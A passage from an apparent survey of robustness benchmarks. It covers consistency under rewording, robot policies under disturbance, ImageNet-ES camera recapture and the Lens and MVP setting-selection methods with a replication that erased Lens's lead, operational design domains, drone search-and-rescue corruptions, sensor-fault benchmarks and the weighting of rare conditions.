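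High accuracy produces some consistency by itself, because correct answers to different versions of a question agree. If a model got each version right independently with probability p, the chance of getting all 24 right would be p²⁴, which is about 48 percent when p is 0.97 and under 1 percent when p is 0.8. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, the models were 95 to 97 percent accurate and gave consistent answers on 81 to 94 percent of questions, far more than if their errors were independent. Models that are highly accurate on a task seem to get the same questions right whatever the phrasing.

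However, the 92.4 percent comes from pooling easy and hard datasets, while a buyer usually compares several models on one task. In that comparison, accuracy can be a poor guide to consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models from the same family differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78 percent of questions and the smaller on 56 percent.

The robot results show the same pattern. Across the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, ordinary success and success with disturbances during the task have a correlation of 0.94, so ordinary success explains about 89 percent of the variation in success under disturbance. Much of that comes from three weak policies. Among the other 14, which all have ordinary success above 87 percent, the share falls to about 59 percent. Five policies score between 97.1 and 98.5 percent in ordinary runs but between 64.6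 and 81.8 percent under disturbance.

Rewording is the disturbance closest to the ones Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used, and the robot results for it seem to fit their claim. No policy in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* lost more than five points when the instruction was reworded during the task. But *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports policies making nearly identical movements when the instruction was meaningless, and reaching for objects that were no longer there. The small losses may therefore reflect policies ignoring their instructions, since rewording would not affect a policy that did so.

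The medical trial is harder to reconcile with the claim. The models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time on their own, but participants using them did so only about a third of the time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues restrict their conclusion to light changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. A patient who forgets to mention a symptom changes the meaning, so the trial doesn't contradict them. But patients do forget symptoms, so the restriction excludes a large part of ordinary use.

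A defender of the claim could reply that the robots haven't mastered anything. LIBERO's test tasks closely resemble its training tasks, and even the best policy failed 72 percent of the time on *RoboLab*'s unfamiliar tasks. Low competence would then explain low robustness, as the claim predicts. But a buyer who accepts this reply can't treat a benchmark score of 97 percent as evidence of mastery, and would need to test whether the policy still works under changed conditions.

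## What happens when a benchmark varies real light and real cameras?

Simulators and software filters only imitate what a camera records. To capture real darkness, glare and noise, a benchmark builder can photograph the same pictures many times while changing the room's lighting and the camera's settings. These photographs are still taken in a laboratory, though, where conditions differ from those in a street or a kitchen.

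### How a photograph forms

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides image capture into four steps. Light enters the lens, the sensor converts it into an electrical signal, the camera's processor reduces noise and adjusts the colours, and the camera saves an image file.

Three camera settings control the brightness of a picture, and each has a side effect. Shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light. A longer time brightens the picture but blurs anything that moves. Aperture is the size of the lens opening. A wide opening such as f/5 admits more light than a narrow one such as f/16 but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. ISO is the camera's sensitivity to light, and raising it brightens the picture but can add noise. On auto exposure, the camera measures the light and chooses settings meant to produce a picture that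 looks good to people.

A badly exposed photograph loses information for good. Each point on the sensor has a maximum reading. If a cloud and the sky behind it both exceed the maximum, both come out pure white, and darkening the file later turns them the same grey. In dim light the problem is noise. If a point on the sensor detects N photons on average, and the electronics add read noise of size r, the ratio of signal to noise is

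$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{N}{\sqrt{N+r^2}}$$

The N under the root comes from the random arrival of photons. If r is 5 (an invented figure), the ratio is about 31 with 1,000 photons and 1.7 with 10. Software can make the darker picture 100 times brighter, but this also multiplies the noise by 100, so the ratio stays at 1.7. *RawVLA* (2026), which simulates camera faults for robots, uses the same principle that brightening an underexposed image restores its average exposure but not its signal-to-noise ratio.

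Filters like those in ImageNet-C are applied to finished photographs, which are usually well exposed. A darkened copy has much less noise than a photograph taken in the dark. Benchmark builders can add artificial noise, but to do so realistically they must know how much noise a given camera produces at each light level.

### 202,000 photographs of a screen

Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES (ES stands for environment and sensor) to vary the light and the camera directly. They set up a large television, two ceiling lamps and a computer-controlled Canon camera in a dark room. They showed 2,000 ImageNet images on the television, ten from each of 200 categories, and photographed each one with the lamps on and with the lamps off.

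The researchers reserved half of the images for development and photographed them at 64 manual settings, combining four values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. They photographed the other half, the test images, at 27 settings, combining three values of each. They also took five shots of every image on auto exposure in each lighting condition. In total, they took 138,000 development photographs and 64,000 test photographs. They then cropped each photograph to the part that showed the image, and three people checked the results against the originals.

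The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 11 models. The last column is for the manual setting that did best on the test images, so it benefits from hindsight.

| Model | Original images | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
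| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | **94.7** | 79.1 | 77.6 | **94.7** |
| DINOv2-g | **94.7** | **84.3** | **79.6** | 94.2 |

The models that do best on the original images also do best on the photographs, but the gaps between models are far wider there. ResNet-50 trails OpenCLIP-h by about 8 points on the originals and by 47 on photographs taken with auto exposure. Some rankings also change, with EfficientNet-B3 almost four points behind SwinV2-B on the originals but slightly ahead with auto exposure.

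Camera settings matter about as much as the model. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the best camera setting does slightly better than OpenCLIP-h with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 24 times as many parameters. Baek and colleagues suggest that researchers may have put too much effort into models and too little into the images those models receive.

For eight of the 11 models, auto exposure did worse than the average manual setting, which is surprising for a mode designed to choose good settings. A bright screen in a dark room may be unusually hard to expose correctly. If the camera takes the dark surroundings into account, it will overexpose the screen. Switching off the lamps, which darkens the surroundings further, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on auto exposure from 34.4 to 30.0 percent. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, part of the 48-point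 gain from auto exposure to the best setting is due to the dark test room.

### Training on captured images and rejecting bad ones

Baek and colleagues also tested whether photographs from the dark room make useful training data. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 original development images. In some runs, they replaced half of these images with photographs of the screen, leaving out any too distorted to identify. The table gives percent accuracy on three test sets.

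| Added to ordinary cropping and flipping | Original images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Photographs of the screen | **86.0** | 51.8 | **55.8** |
| All of these | 84.0 | **57.9** | 53.7 |

Software augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not raise it on ImageNet-ES. On this experiment alone, a gain on synthetic corruptions is weak evidence of a gain under real changes of light and exposure. Yet the ready-made ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix beat the plain one by 11 points on the average manual setting and by 21 on auto exposure. Baek and colleagues list that network as pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the extra data may explain some of the difference. The six-point gain from photographs of the screen is also easy to explain,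 because the training and test photographs came from the same room, screen and camera. Nobody has shown that this gain would hold with a different camera.

If a model can't classify a bad photograph correctly, software might at least detect the problem and prompt the user for another. Such detectors score how similar an image is to those the model was trained on. Baek and colleagues tested five of them with EfficientNet-B0, and counted a detector as right when it accepted images that the model classified correctly and rejected the rest.

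The usual tests of such detectors use pictures of things outside the model's categories, and a recent method called ViM did best on them. On ImageNet-ES, ViM and another recent method, ASH, were the worst of the five, and ViM accepted many photographs taken at settings where the model was almost always wrong. A much older method, which uses only the probability the model gives its top answer, did better. A company that chose its detector by the usual tests could end up with one that fails to flag pictures ruined by bad exposure.

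### Printed pictures and Lens

A television emits its own light, so room lamps affect it less than they would a real object. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the 1,000 test images on A4 plastic banners, fixed each banner to a board 28 centimetres from the camera and photographed it under six lighting conditions. They used the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots, which produced 192,000 photographs, and named the dataset ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

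They used both datasets to test Lens, a method that chooses the camera setting to suit the model. Lens photographs a scene s at every candidate setting p, runs the model on all the photographs, and keeps the one on which the model is most confident:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\ \max_{c}\ P_M\big(c\mid x_{s,p}\big)$$

Here x is the photograph and P_M(c | x) is the probability that model M gives to category c. Lens needs no labels or retraining, but it depends on the model being more confident when its prediction is right. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 12 versions of the models.

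| How the setting is chosen | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES-Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Auto exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Best single setting | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each image and model | **95.4** | **77.3** |

The two "best" rows use the correct answers, so no real camera could match them reliably. Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both datasets. Lens also did much better than adapting the model to the images. The method of Schneider and colleagues recomputes a network's internal averages from recent images. It raised a small ResNet-18 from 13.1 to 20.0 percent on the prints, while Lens raised it to 34.6 percent.

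Taking 27 photographs of each scene took 2.41 seconds, but choosing from only the 18 quickest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds. This restriction didn't reduce EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the screen, but on the prints its accuracy fell from 39.6 to 31.4 percent, presumably because a short exposure collects too little light from an object that doesn't glow. Even the shorter delay is long for driving, since a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than four metres in 0.16 seconds.

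### A repeat without the advantage

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tried to reproduce the advantage of Lens. They picked 20 of the 1,000 images at random, printed them on vinyl, and photographed them in a dark room with a Sony camera under five strengths of studio light. They used the same 27 manual settings and 12 model versions.

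The published description of ImageNet-ES-Diverse leaves out how the researchers scaled each image for printing, so Yuan and colleagues inferred it from the size of the released photographs. Their closest reconstruction prints one pixel of the original per dot at 600 dots per inch, which makes a typical image about two centimetres wide on a white page. They also made prints 13 centimetres wide, and photographed both sizes with a wide view and with the lens zoomed in. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and its last row gives accuracy on the released photographs of the same 20 images.

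| Setup | Auto exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |
| ImageNet-ES-Diverse | 28.4 | **49.0** | 51.5 | 74.6 |

Lens leads by more than 20 points on the released photographs and trails by 0.6 to 1.6 points in all four new setups. The new results are best read as a tie because they cover only 20 images. The choice of images can't explain the change, because Lens has its large lead on the released photographs of the same 20 images.

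The tie also hides opposite effects on different models. In the setup with small prints and a wide view, Lens raised ResNet-50's score from 20 to 33 percent but lowered DINOv2-b's from 83 to 76 percent. On the released photographs, Lens helped every model.

Print size affects accuracy even more than the choice between Lens and auto exposure. Switching from small prints in a wide view to large prints in close-up raised accuracy under auto exposure by 34 points, with the same images, models, lamp and manual settings. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 20 to 71 percent. A reader who saw only one of these figures might mistake it for a measure of the model's robustness to lighting, but most of it depends on print size.

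Yuan and colleagues suggest four reasons why their closest reconstruction still differs from the original. The released photographs look blurrier than theirs, so the printing or focusing may have been worse. The lighting and cameras also differed. Neither lighting arrangement seems extreme, but the cameras may expose and process pictures differently.

The remaining suggested explanation is metering, the light measurement that auto exposure relies on. A camera that meters the whole frame may expose correctly for a large white page but leave the small picture in the middle too dark. The released automatic shots do look dark. But Yuan and colleagues also placed small prints on a white page and metered the whole frame, and auto exposure still worked adequately. Metering could therefore explain the gap only in combination with another factor, such as how a particular camera handles bright areas.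 Settling this would require the original print files and uncropped photographs, which Yuan and colleagues did not have.

The released photographs are still valid despite this result, because cameras in use also meter badly at times, for instance when a dark animal stands in snow. Lens might help in those cases, but the evidence suggests that its 26-point advantage doesn't hold across cameras and models in general.

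Choosing better camera settings could still improve accuracy. In the small-print, wide-view setup, at least one setting led to the right answer 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for auto exposure. Lens often fails to find such a setting because models can be confident in wrong answers. Baek and colleagues had already named this overconfidence as a weakness of the method.

### Four real objects

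Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) on black cloth under three kinds of lighting, using 288 manual camera settings. Accuracy averaged 62.5 percent with auto exposure, 51.4 percent with Lens, and 97.9 percent with the best setting for each object.

This only weakly supports the result from the prints. Each model was tested on only 12 combinations of object and lighting, so the 11-point difference between auto exposure and Lens is little more than one combination per model. Lens also had 288 photographs to choose from instead of 27, which gave it more chances to pick one that the model confidently misclassified.

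The 97.9 percent is even less informative, because Yuan and colleagues accepted any of 118 ImageNet categories for the dog, 12 for the cars and three for the frog. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 categories for each of an object's 288 photographs would be right at least once about 88 percent of the time, averaged over the four objects. The ceiling for the prints is more trustworthy, because random guessing would reach only about 13 percent with 27 guesses among 200 categories.

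### What recapture adds and leaves out

Photographing a screen or a print replaces the artificial filter with other artifacts. The screen glows, the print has its own dots and limited detail, and both are flat, so a lamp can't make a pictured object cast a shadow on itself. Researchers also have to crop the photo, and the crop may exclude most of the area the camera measured to set its exposure. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting these choices, testing in several setups, and photographing real scenes directly.

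The datasets also leave out movement. The camera and the picture both stay still, so a shutter speed of a quarter of a second brightens the photograph without blurring it. On a moving robot, the same setting would blur the whole image. Leaving out movement therefore removes the main reason to choose a camera setting carefully.

Choi, Park and Kim (2026), in *[Emerging Ideas] Artificial Tripartite Intelligence*, added camera movement by mounting a phone on a toy car that drove repeatedly around a track past a real object, such as a tennis ball or a laptop. The phone had to name the object on each lap, which took about three seconds. In dim light, auto exposure lengthened the exposure and the pictures blurred. Choi and colleagues replaced auto exposure with a rule that shortens the exposure when the phone's motion sensors detect movement, up to a limit that depends on the light. A learned adjustment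 then fine-tunes the setting using the model's confidence and the picture's sharpness.

The table shows percent accuracy across eight objects, with 50 laps each. In the last column, a larger remote model handled some of the laps where the phone's own model was unsure.

| Camera control | Model on the phone | With help from a remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone's video stabilization | 20.0 | 21.0 |
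| Auto exposure | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Motion rule | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| Motion rule and learned adjustment | **80.3** | **88.0** |

Most of the improvement came from the simple rule. The learned adjustment added 2.5 points on the phone alone, and in bright light learning brought only marginal gains. These results are compatible with the tie that Yuan and colleagues found, because auto exposure may be hard to beat when nothing moves but easy to beat when a moving camera has too little light. The experiment used one phone, one track and eight objects, but the objects were real and the blur came from real movement.

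The benefit of better camera control also depends on the camera's hardware. *JOCA* (2025) optimizes hardware and exposure control together, but only in simulation, where researchers can change the size of a sensor's pixels without building a new sensor.

### Sensor control for vision-language models

Later work applies the same idea to models that learn from images and text. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, start from a version of CLIP and, like Lens, photograph each scene at 27 settings. Instead of trusting the model's confidence, they compare the internal signals that each photograph produces in the network with those that ordinary ImageNet pictures produce. For photograph i the score is

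$$S_i=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert\mu_{i,l}-\mu_{s,l}\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma^2_{i,l}-\sigma^2_{s,l}\rVert^2\Big)$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the signals in layer l, and s marks the ordinary pictures. Their method, MVP, keeps the five photographs with the highest scores, makes 64 versions of each by cropping and flipping, discards all but the 3 percent with the most certain predictions, and takes a vote. The table gives accuracy in percent for the same version of CLIP throughout.

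| Method | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 52.57 | 39.47 |
| Auto exposure with the best software adaptation | 58.17 | 41.70 |
| Lens | 84.40 | 64.68 |
| Vote over all 27 settings | 87.25 | 66.37 |
| MVP | **87.85** | **67.28** |

Im and colleagues also tried to make up for poor exposure by varying the brightness, hue and saturation of the automatic shots. On ImageNet-ES, this lowered the accuracy of all seven adaptation methods they tested, by 0.3 to 8.1 points. This fits the argument that software can't recover what the sensor didn't record. It isn't a strict test, because the edits were general variations rather than attempts to correct each photograph.

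Voting accounts for most of MVP's advantage over Lens. A vote over all 27 settings, without selecting photographs by score, comes within a point of the full method. Someone with a fixed camera and a few seconds could get most of the benefit by taking several exposures and voting. Im and colleagues recommend the method for static scenes, such as those in surveillance and inspection.

The 26-point lead over software adaptation on the prints is harder to interpret. Im and colleagues tested MVP only on the two ImageNet-ES datasets, so the lead includes the effect of whatever made auto exposure perform so badly there. The small lead over Lens is less affected by this problem because both methods use the manual photographs.

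A more radical approach skips much of the camera's processing. *Allegory of the Cave* (2026) trains a vision-language model on data close to the sensor's raw measurements, together with the ISO, exposure time and aperture. This avoids losses from the skipped processing, but it can't make up for light the sensor never collected.

### How often does each setting occur?

The average over the 27 manual settings weights them all equally. The brightest combination (1/4 of a second, f/5, ISO 16,000) gives a picture about 164,000 times as bright as the darkest (1/1000 of a second, f/16, ISO 250). In any one room, most of these settings would make the picture much too dark or much too bright, and a working camera would almost never use them. ResNet-50's average of 50.2 percent therefore doesn't estimate its accuracy with any real camera. The lighting conditions have the same problem, since the datasets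 don't indicate how often a user's room resembles each of the six.

The weights affect what one can conclude from the photographs. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both datasets to test whether software corruptions can identify the images that need an expensive physical test. They applied nine corruptions at two severities to each original image and averaged the probability that a model gave to the right answer. They then took the images that the model had classified correctly when uncorrupted, ranked them from lowest average probability to highest, and checked which ones the model misclassified when a camera photographed them from the screen or the print.

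Across 44 models under mild conditions, the 20 percent of images scored as riskiest accounted for 67 percent of the failures on the screen and 45 percent on prints. When images were ranked by the model's confidence in the original image instead, the figures were 58 and 36 percent. Most of the predictive power disappeared when Wei and colleagues swapped the scores between images of the same category, so the corruptions measure something about the individual image beyond its category. Synthetic tests can therefore help plan physical ones, though they can't replace them.

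Under the most extreme conditions for prints, where the models averaged below 20 percent accuracy, the ranking was hardly better than chance. A company would have to check how many of its own cameras' pictures are that bad to know whether the method would save it any work.

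## Can a benchmark be built from conditions measured in the field?

The photographs in ImageNet-ES capture real light, but researchers chose the lamps and camera settings without any record of the conditions that working cameras meet. A benchmark builder could start from the deployment site instead. The procedure would have six steps:

1. Define where and when the system will operate.
2. Log the conditions there.
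3. Estimate how often each condition occurs, and how often conditions occur together.
4. Collect or simulate test cases in each condition, at the strengths found in the log.
5. Measure accuracy in each condition and weight the results by frequency.
6. Compare the predicted accuracy with later results in the field.

Accuracy in use is a weighted sum of the accuracies measured on the test cases, with weights taken from the log. Different groups have carried out most of these steps, but none appears to have completed all six for a single benchmark.

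### A vocabulary for conditions

The car industry has done the most work on defining where a system will operate, because a driverless car that is safe on a dry motorway may be dangerous on an icy lane. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification known as PAS 1883, defines the ODD as the static and dynamic attributes within which a driving system should function safely. It informed the international standard ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sets requirements for a hierarchy of operating conditions. The current version of PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to ISO 34503.

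According to *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019), the driverless taxi company Waymo defined its domain by geography, road type, speed range, weather, time of day and local traffic law. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents a domain as a set of combinations of such attributes, for example (motorway, night, heavy rain). Five attributes with four values each would give 1,024 combinations.

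A shared vocabulary for describing conditions helps benchmark builders notice which ones their data lacks. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one engineer told interviewers that sorting camera data by the descriptions in an operational design domain (ODD) can reveal gaps. Another said that some of the data an ODD requires, such as images containing animals, is still hard to collect.

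An operational design domain (ODD) lists conditions but not how often they occur. The ODDs for two cities can both include heavy rain, even if it falls on two days a year in one city and a hundred in the other. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024) accounts for frequency by describing a driving domain as a probability distribution over weather parameters.

Labels such as "rain" describe a model's input only loosely. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of conditions that people describe from the distribution of sensor data. Two cameras can record the same rain differently, and one camera's images can change as its sensor ages. A useful log would therefore include measurements such as light level and exposure time as well as labels.

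### Counting conditions

According to the 2019 industry review, Uber's driverless car project began by having people drive through an area to record it. Staff then tagged the camera and laser-scanner footage with features of the road and other road users, and used the tags to list the situations a car would have to handle.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes a way to turn such records into frequencies. The manufacturer estimates an operational profile, a set of weights like those Zhao and colleagues use, and updates it with data from cars in use. A move to another city requires new estimates. The proposal covers logging and counting well, but it is a plan for a fleet, not a public benchmark.

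Field measurements need to record how often conditions occur together, as well as how often each occurs. Suppose a rescue service makes 30 percent of its flights at night and 20 percent in rain. The share made in rain at night could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. It would be 6 percent if the two conditions were independent, but people may be more likely to go missing on wet nights. Drenkow and Unberath used linked corruptions to show that such combinations can change which model is best.

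Public weather records could supply some of the frequencies if researchers measured performance in the units meteorologists use. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) measured how well radar and lidar (laser distance sensors) detected pedestrians in reproducible rain and fog, and used the results to improve a model that predicts the maximum detection range for rain and fog levels chosen by the user. With such a model, a city could estimate detection ranges from its hourly rainfall records without waiting for a storm, although detection range is only one part of a car's performance.

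Yu and colleagues combine language models' refusal rates with the frequency of each topic in users' queries to estimate exposure to harmful content. On a benchmark called AIR 2024, models refuse harmful requests about sexual content and about violence and extremism at similar rates. But sexual content is far more common in users' queries, so they estimate that exposure to it is about ten times as frequent as exposure to violence and extremism.

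### Searching for people in the dark

*AegisBench* shows how much a careful benchmark builder can achieve without a log. Emergency agencies fly drones to look for missing people and use software to scan the footage. The two standard image collections for this task, HERIDAL and SARD, show people in calm, clear daylight, though many searches take place at night or after floods, fires and storms. HERIDAL contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness, and SARD contains lower-altitude video frames of actors playing lost or injured people.

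The benchmark adds nine corruptions to these images, grouped by the disasters that cause them: flood, wildfire, storm and earthquake. Each is based on the physics of the condition. The smoke and dust corruptions use the optical equation that Kar and colleagues used for fog, with grey scattered light for smoke and brown for dust. At the three severities, the smoke lets through an average of about 70, 45 and 25 percent of the light from the ground. For low light, the software converts pixel values back into amounts of light, reduces the light and adds a blue twilight tint. It also adds noise, which ordinary darkening filters leave out, and makes it stronger relative to the signal as the picture darkens.

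Except for rain, each corruption's severities are based on a statistic, such as brightness for low light. The builders checked on 20 images that this statistic moved, on average, in the right direction from one severity to the next. No simple statistic isolates rain, so its severities are defined as 120, 350 and 800 streaks per million pixels.

A detector gives each possible person a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. *AegisBench* uses clear images to set one threshold for each detector and image collection, then keeps it in every other condition. Choosing the best threshold for each condition would overstate performance, because a search team can't retune its software during a mission.

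The table shows recall, the percentage of people present that each detector found, for three detectors with very different designs. The column headings give the share of the original light that remains.

| Images and detector | Clear | 33% | 13% | 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 74.5 | **45.1** | **11.0** | 0.0 |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | **79.2** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 76.9 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
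| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 87.9 | **41.9** | **7.7** | 0.0 |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 88.8 | 26.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | **89.1** | 18.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

No detector found anyone at the darkest level, which corresponds to dim dusk, not full night. The fixed thresholds don't explain this, because average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that covers all thresholds, was 0.010 or lower for every detector at that level.

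An agency that knew how often it flew in poor light could use these figures to choose a detector. On SARD, YOLOv11 leads Faster R-CNN by 1.2 points in clear conditions and trails it by 23.5 points when a third of the light remains. If these were the only two conditions, Faster R-CNN would find more people overall when more than about one case in 20 was in the darker one. YOLOv11's lead in clear conditions could also be due to chance, since two other training runs of the same detector scored 87.4 and 88.5 percent.

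Faster R-CNN's recall on SARD drops from 42 percent at the first low-light level to 8 percent at the second, so it matters how dark the searches are. Because nobody fitted the severities to real incidents, an agency can't tell which level matches its own evening flights. It could easily find out by measuring the light with a sensor on the drone. The same sensor could warn the operator when it is too dark for the software, which would otherwise show no detections whether or not anyone was there.

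To check the simulated darkness, the researchers tested the SARD-trained YOLOv11 detector on 300 real night photographs from VisDrone, a collection of drone images. The detector found 2 of the 759 people. This is close to the simulated result, but darkness may not be the only cause, because the photographs show lit city streets instead of open country. A test on daytime photographs of the same places would separate the effect of darkness from that of the setting, and the researchers name it as the first check to add.

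They also tried to fix the problem by training the detectors on images at the two milder low-light levels. YOLOv11's recall at the darkest level rose from zero to 18.8 percent, but it found only 4 of the 759 people in the real night photographs. A developer who relied on the simulated test would have reported substantial progress, when detection in real images had barely improved. This is a small version of the comparison in the last step of the procedure, and it suggests that the step is still needed when the simulated optics are realistic.

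Another result shows that the builder must log more than the name of a condition. The strongest motion blur removed nearly every detection on HERIDAL but left recall between 33 and 48 percent on SARD. The blur was 100 pixels long on HERIDAL's large images and 16 on SARD's small ones, though most people in both datasets were between about 32 and 96 pixels across. To reproduce the shake of a particular drone, a builder would need to know the length of the blur relative to the size of a person in the image.

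### Setting severities from records

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) come closer to fitting severities to real weather. They tested 26 crowd-counting models under 23 corruptions. For rain, they kept the contrast and colour saturation of the simulated images within the range found in real photographs labelled as rainy. They did the same for snow with brightness and saturation. They also set the length of motion blur relative to the distance between neighbouring heads, which avoids the problem with blur in *AegisBench*.

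Photographs of rain show how strong it can look, but not how often it falls. Hasan and Peng give all 23 corruptions equal weight, so rain and snow together count for 9 percent of the score. The choice of weights could greatly affect the score, because some corruptions cause much more error than others. On average across models, datasets and severities, blur in the distant part of the scene almost doubled the counting error, while cast shadows raised it by 11.5 percent.

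Other recent benchmark builders set severities by eye or by formula. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026), in *PerturbationDrive*, had three people strengthen each effect until they could no longer tell from the picture how to drive. The benchmark's strongest setting is just below that point. This keeps the test fair, since a person could still drive, but it doesn't show whether conditions on any real road get that bad. *DRIVE-C* (2026) uses the same five severity values, from 0.08 to 0.75, for every corruption.

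Sensor faults should be easier to model from field records, because many factories already log them. Two benchmarks from 2026 show that current practice is still far from this. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* tests forecasts of air pollution, wind turbine output, transformer readings and road traffic. Its eight faults come from studies of real sensors, but the final settings for several of them, including the timing faults, were chosen for comparability "rather than estimated from field prevalence". *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests models that estimate one quantity from other sensors, such as heart rate from a wristband. It applies ten faults and sets the strongest at three standard deviations of a sensor's normal readings, following a rule of thumb for spotting anomalies.

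The two benchmarks disagree about what counts as severe, although two researchers worked on both. The strongest noise in the forecasting benchmark has a standard deviation equal to that of the normal readings. Brandt and colleagues use 20 levels of noise, and 14 of them are stronger than that. (The tests may still be similarly hard, because Brandt and colleagues disturb one sensor at a time and the forecasting benchmark disturbs up to half of them.)

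Severity levels based on the spread of a sensor's normal readings also have little to do with how sensors fail. If an outdoor thermometer's readings had a standard deviation of 10 degrees over the year, the mildest constant error in Brandt and colleagues' scheme would be 1.5 degrees and the strongest 30. The test would never include a thermometer that read half a degree too high, which seems a more likely fault.

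Brandt and colleagues found that every model performed worse than a constant guess in at least one setting. A factory operator can't tell from this whether to worry, because the score weights every fault, sensor and severity equally. Brandt and colleagues cite research on how common faults are in deployed sensor networks, but only to show that the same types of fault recur.

Users of the forecasting benchmark can at least easily change the strength of the faults and how often each severity occurs to match their own system's records. A factory with good maintenance logs could therefore start from the existing software. The benchmark's creators describe the standard version as a way to screen models, and say that use in a specific deployment requires validation against the faults recorded there.

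### Enough examples of rare conditions

A random sample of cases from the field would have the right mix of conditions but very few examples of the rare ones. If a condition makes up 1 percent of use, a random test set of 2,000 cases will contain about 20 examples. For a model with accuracy a on n independent cases, the 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 50 percent of 20 cases right, the margin of error is 22 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be 30 percent or 70 percent. With 400 cases, the margin is about 5 points.

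The builder can collect extra examples of a rare condition and correct for the oversampling by weighting the results. Suppose a model is right on 50 percent of the rare cases and 90.4 percent of the others, for an overall accuracy of 90 percent.

| Test set of 2,000 cases | Margin for the rare condition | Margin for overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random: about 20 rare, 1,980 other | 22 points | 1.3 points |
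| Planned: 400 rare, 1,600 other | 4.9 points | 1.4 points |

The planned test gives a far better estimate for the rare condition, with almost no loss of overall precision. Without weights, however, its score would be badly wrong. The plain average over the 2,000 cases would be about 82 percent, because rare cases make up a fifth of the test set.

Finding 400 examples by random sampling would mean going through about 40,000 cases. If a log records the light level or rainfall for each case, software can pick out the relevant ones, and people need to label only those. The weight can be calculated from the same log without any labels.

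The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but successive frames from one drone flight are nearly identical. Suppose the 400 images come from 20 flights, 20 from each, and results within a flight have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure). The 400 images then carry about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 11. A builder should therefore spread the images over as many flights as possible.

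Errors in the weights affect the estimate of harm more than the estimate of overall accuracy. If the rare condition makes up 2 percent of use instead of 1, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, but the number of mistakes in that condition doubles. If each mistake is a missing person the software overlooked, the agency needs a good estimate of the weight.

### Comparing the forecast with the field

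Driverless taxis have some of the most detailed public records of performance in use. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims that applied the weighting step with places as the conditions, adjusting its figures for human drivers by postal area so that the comparison reflected where the taxis drove.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) compares Waymo's crashes across four US metropolitan areas. It estimates that Waymo's taxis drove about 116 million miles in total over the period covered, ranging from 7.3 million in Austin to 46.6 million in Phoenix. The official crash reports don't include mileage, so the estimate relies on totals that Waymo published. The reports also cover three versions of the driving software. So even with unusually good records, it is hard to tell how one version performed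 in one set of conditions.

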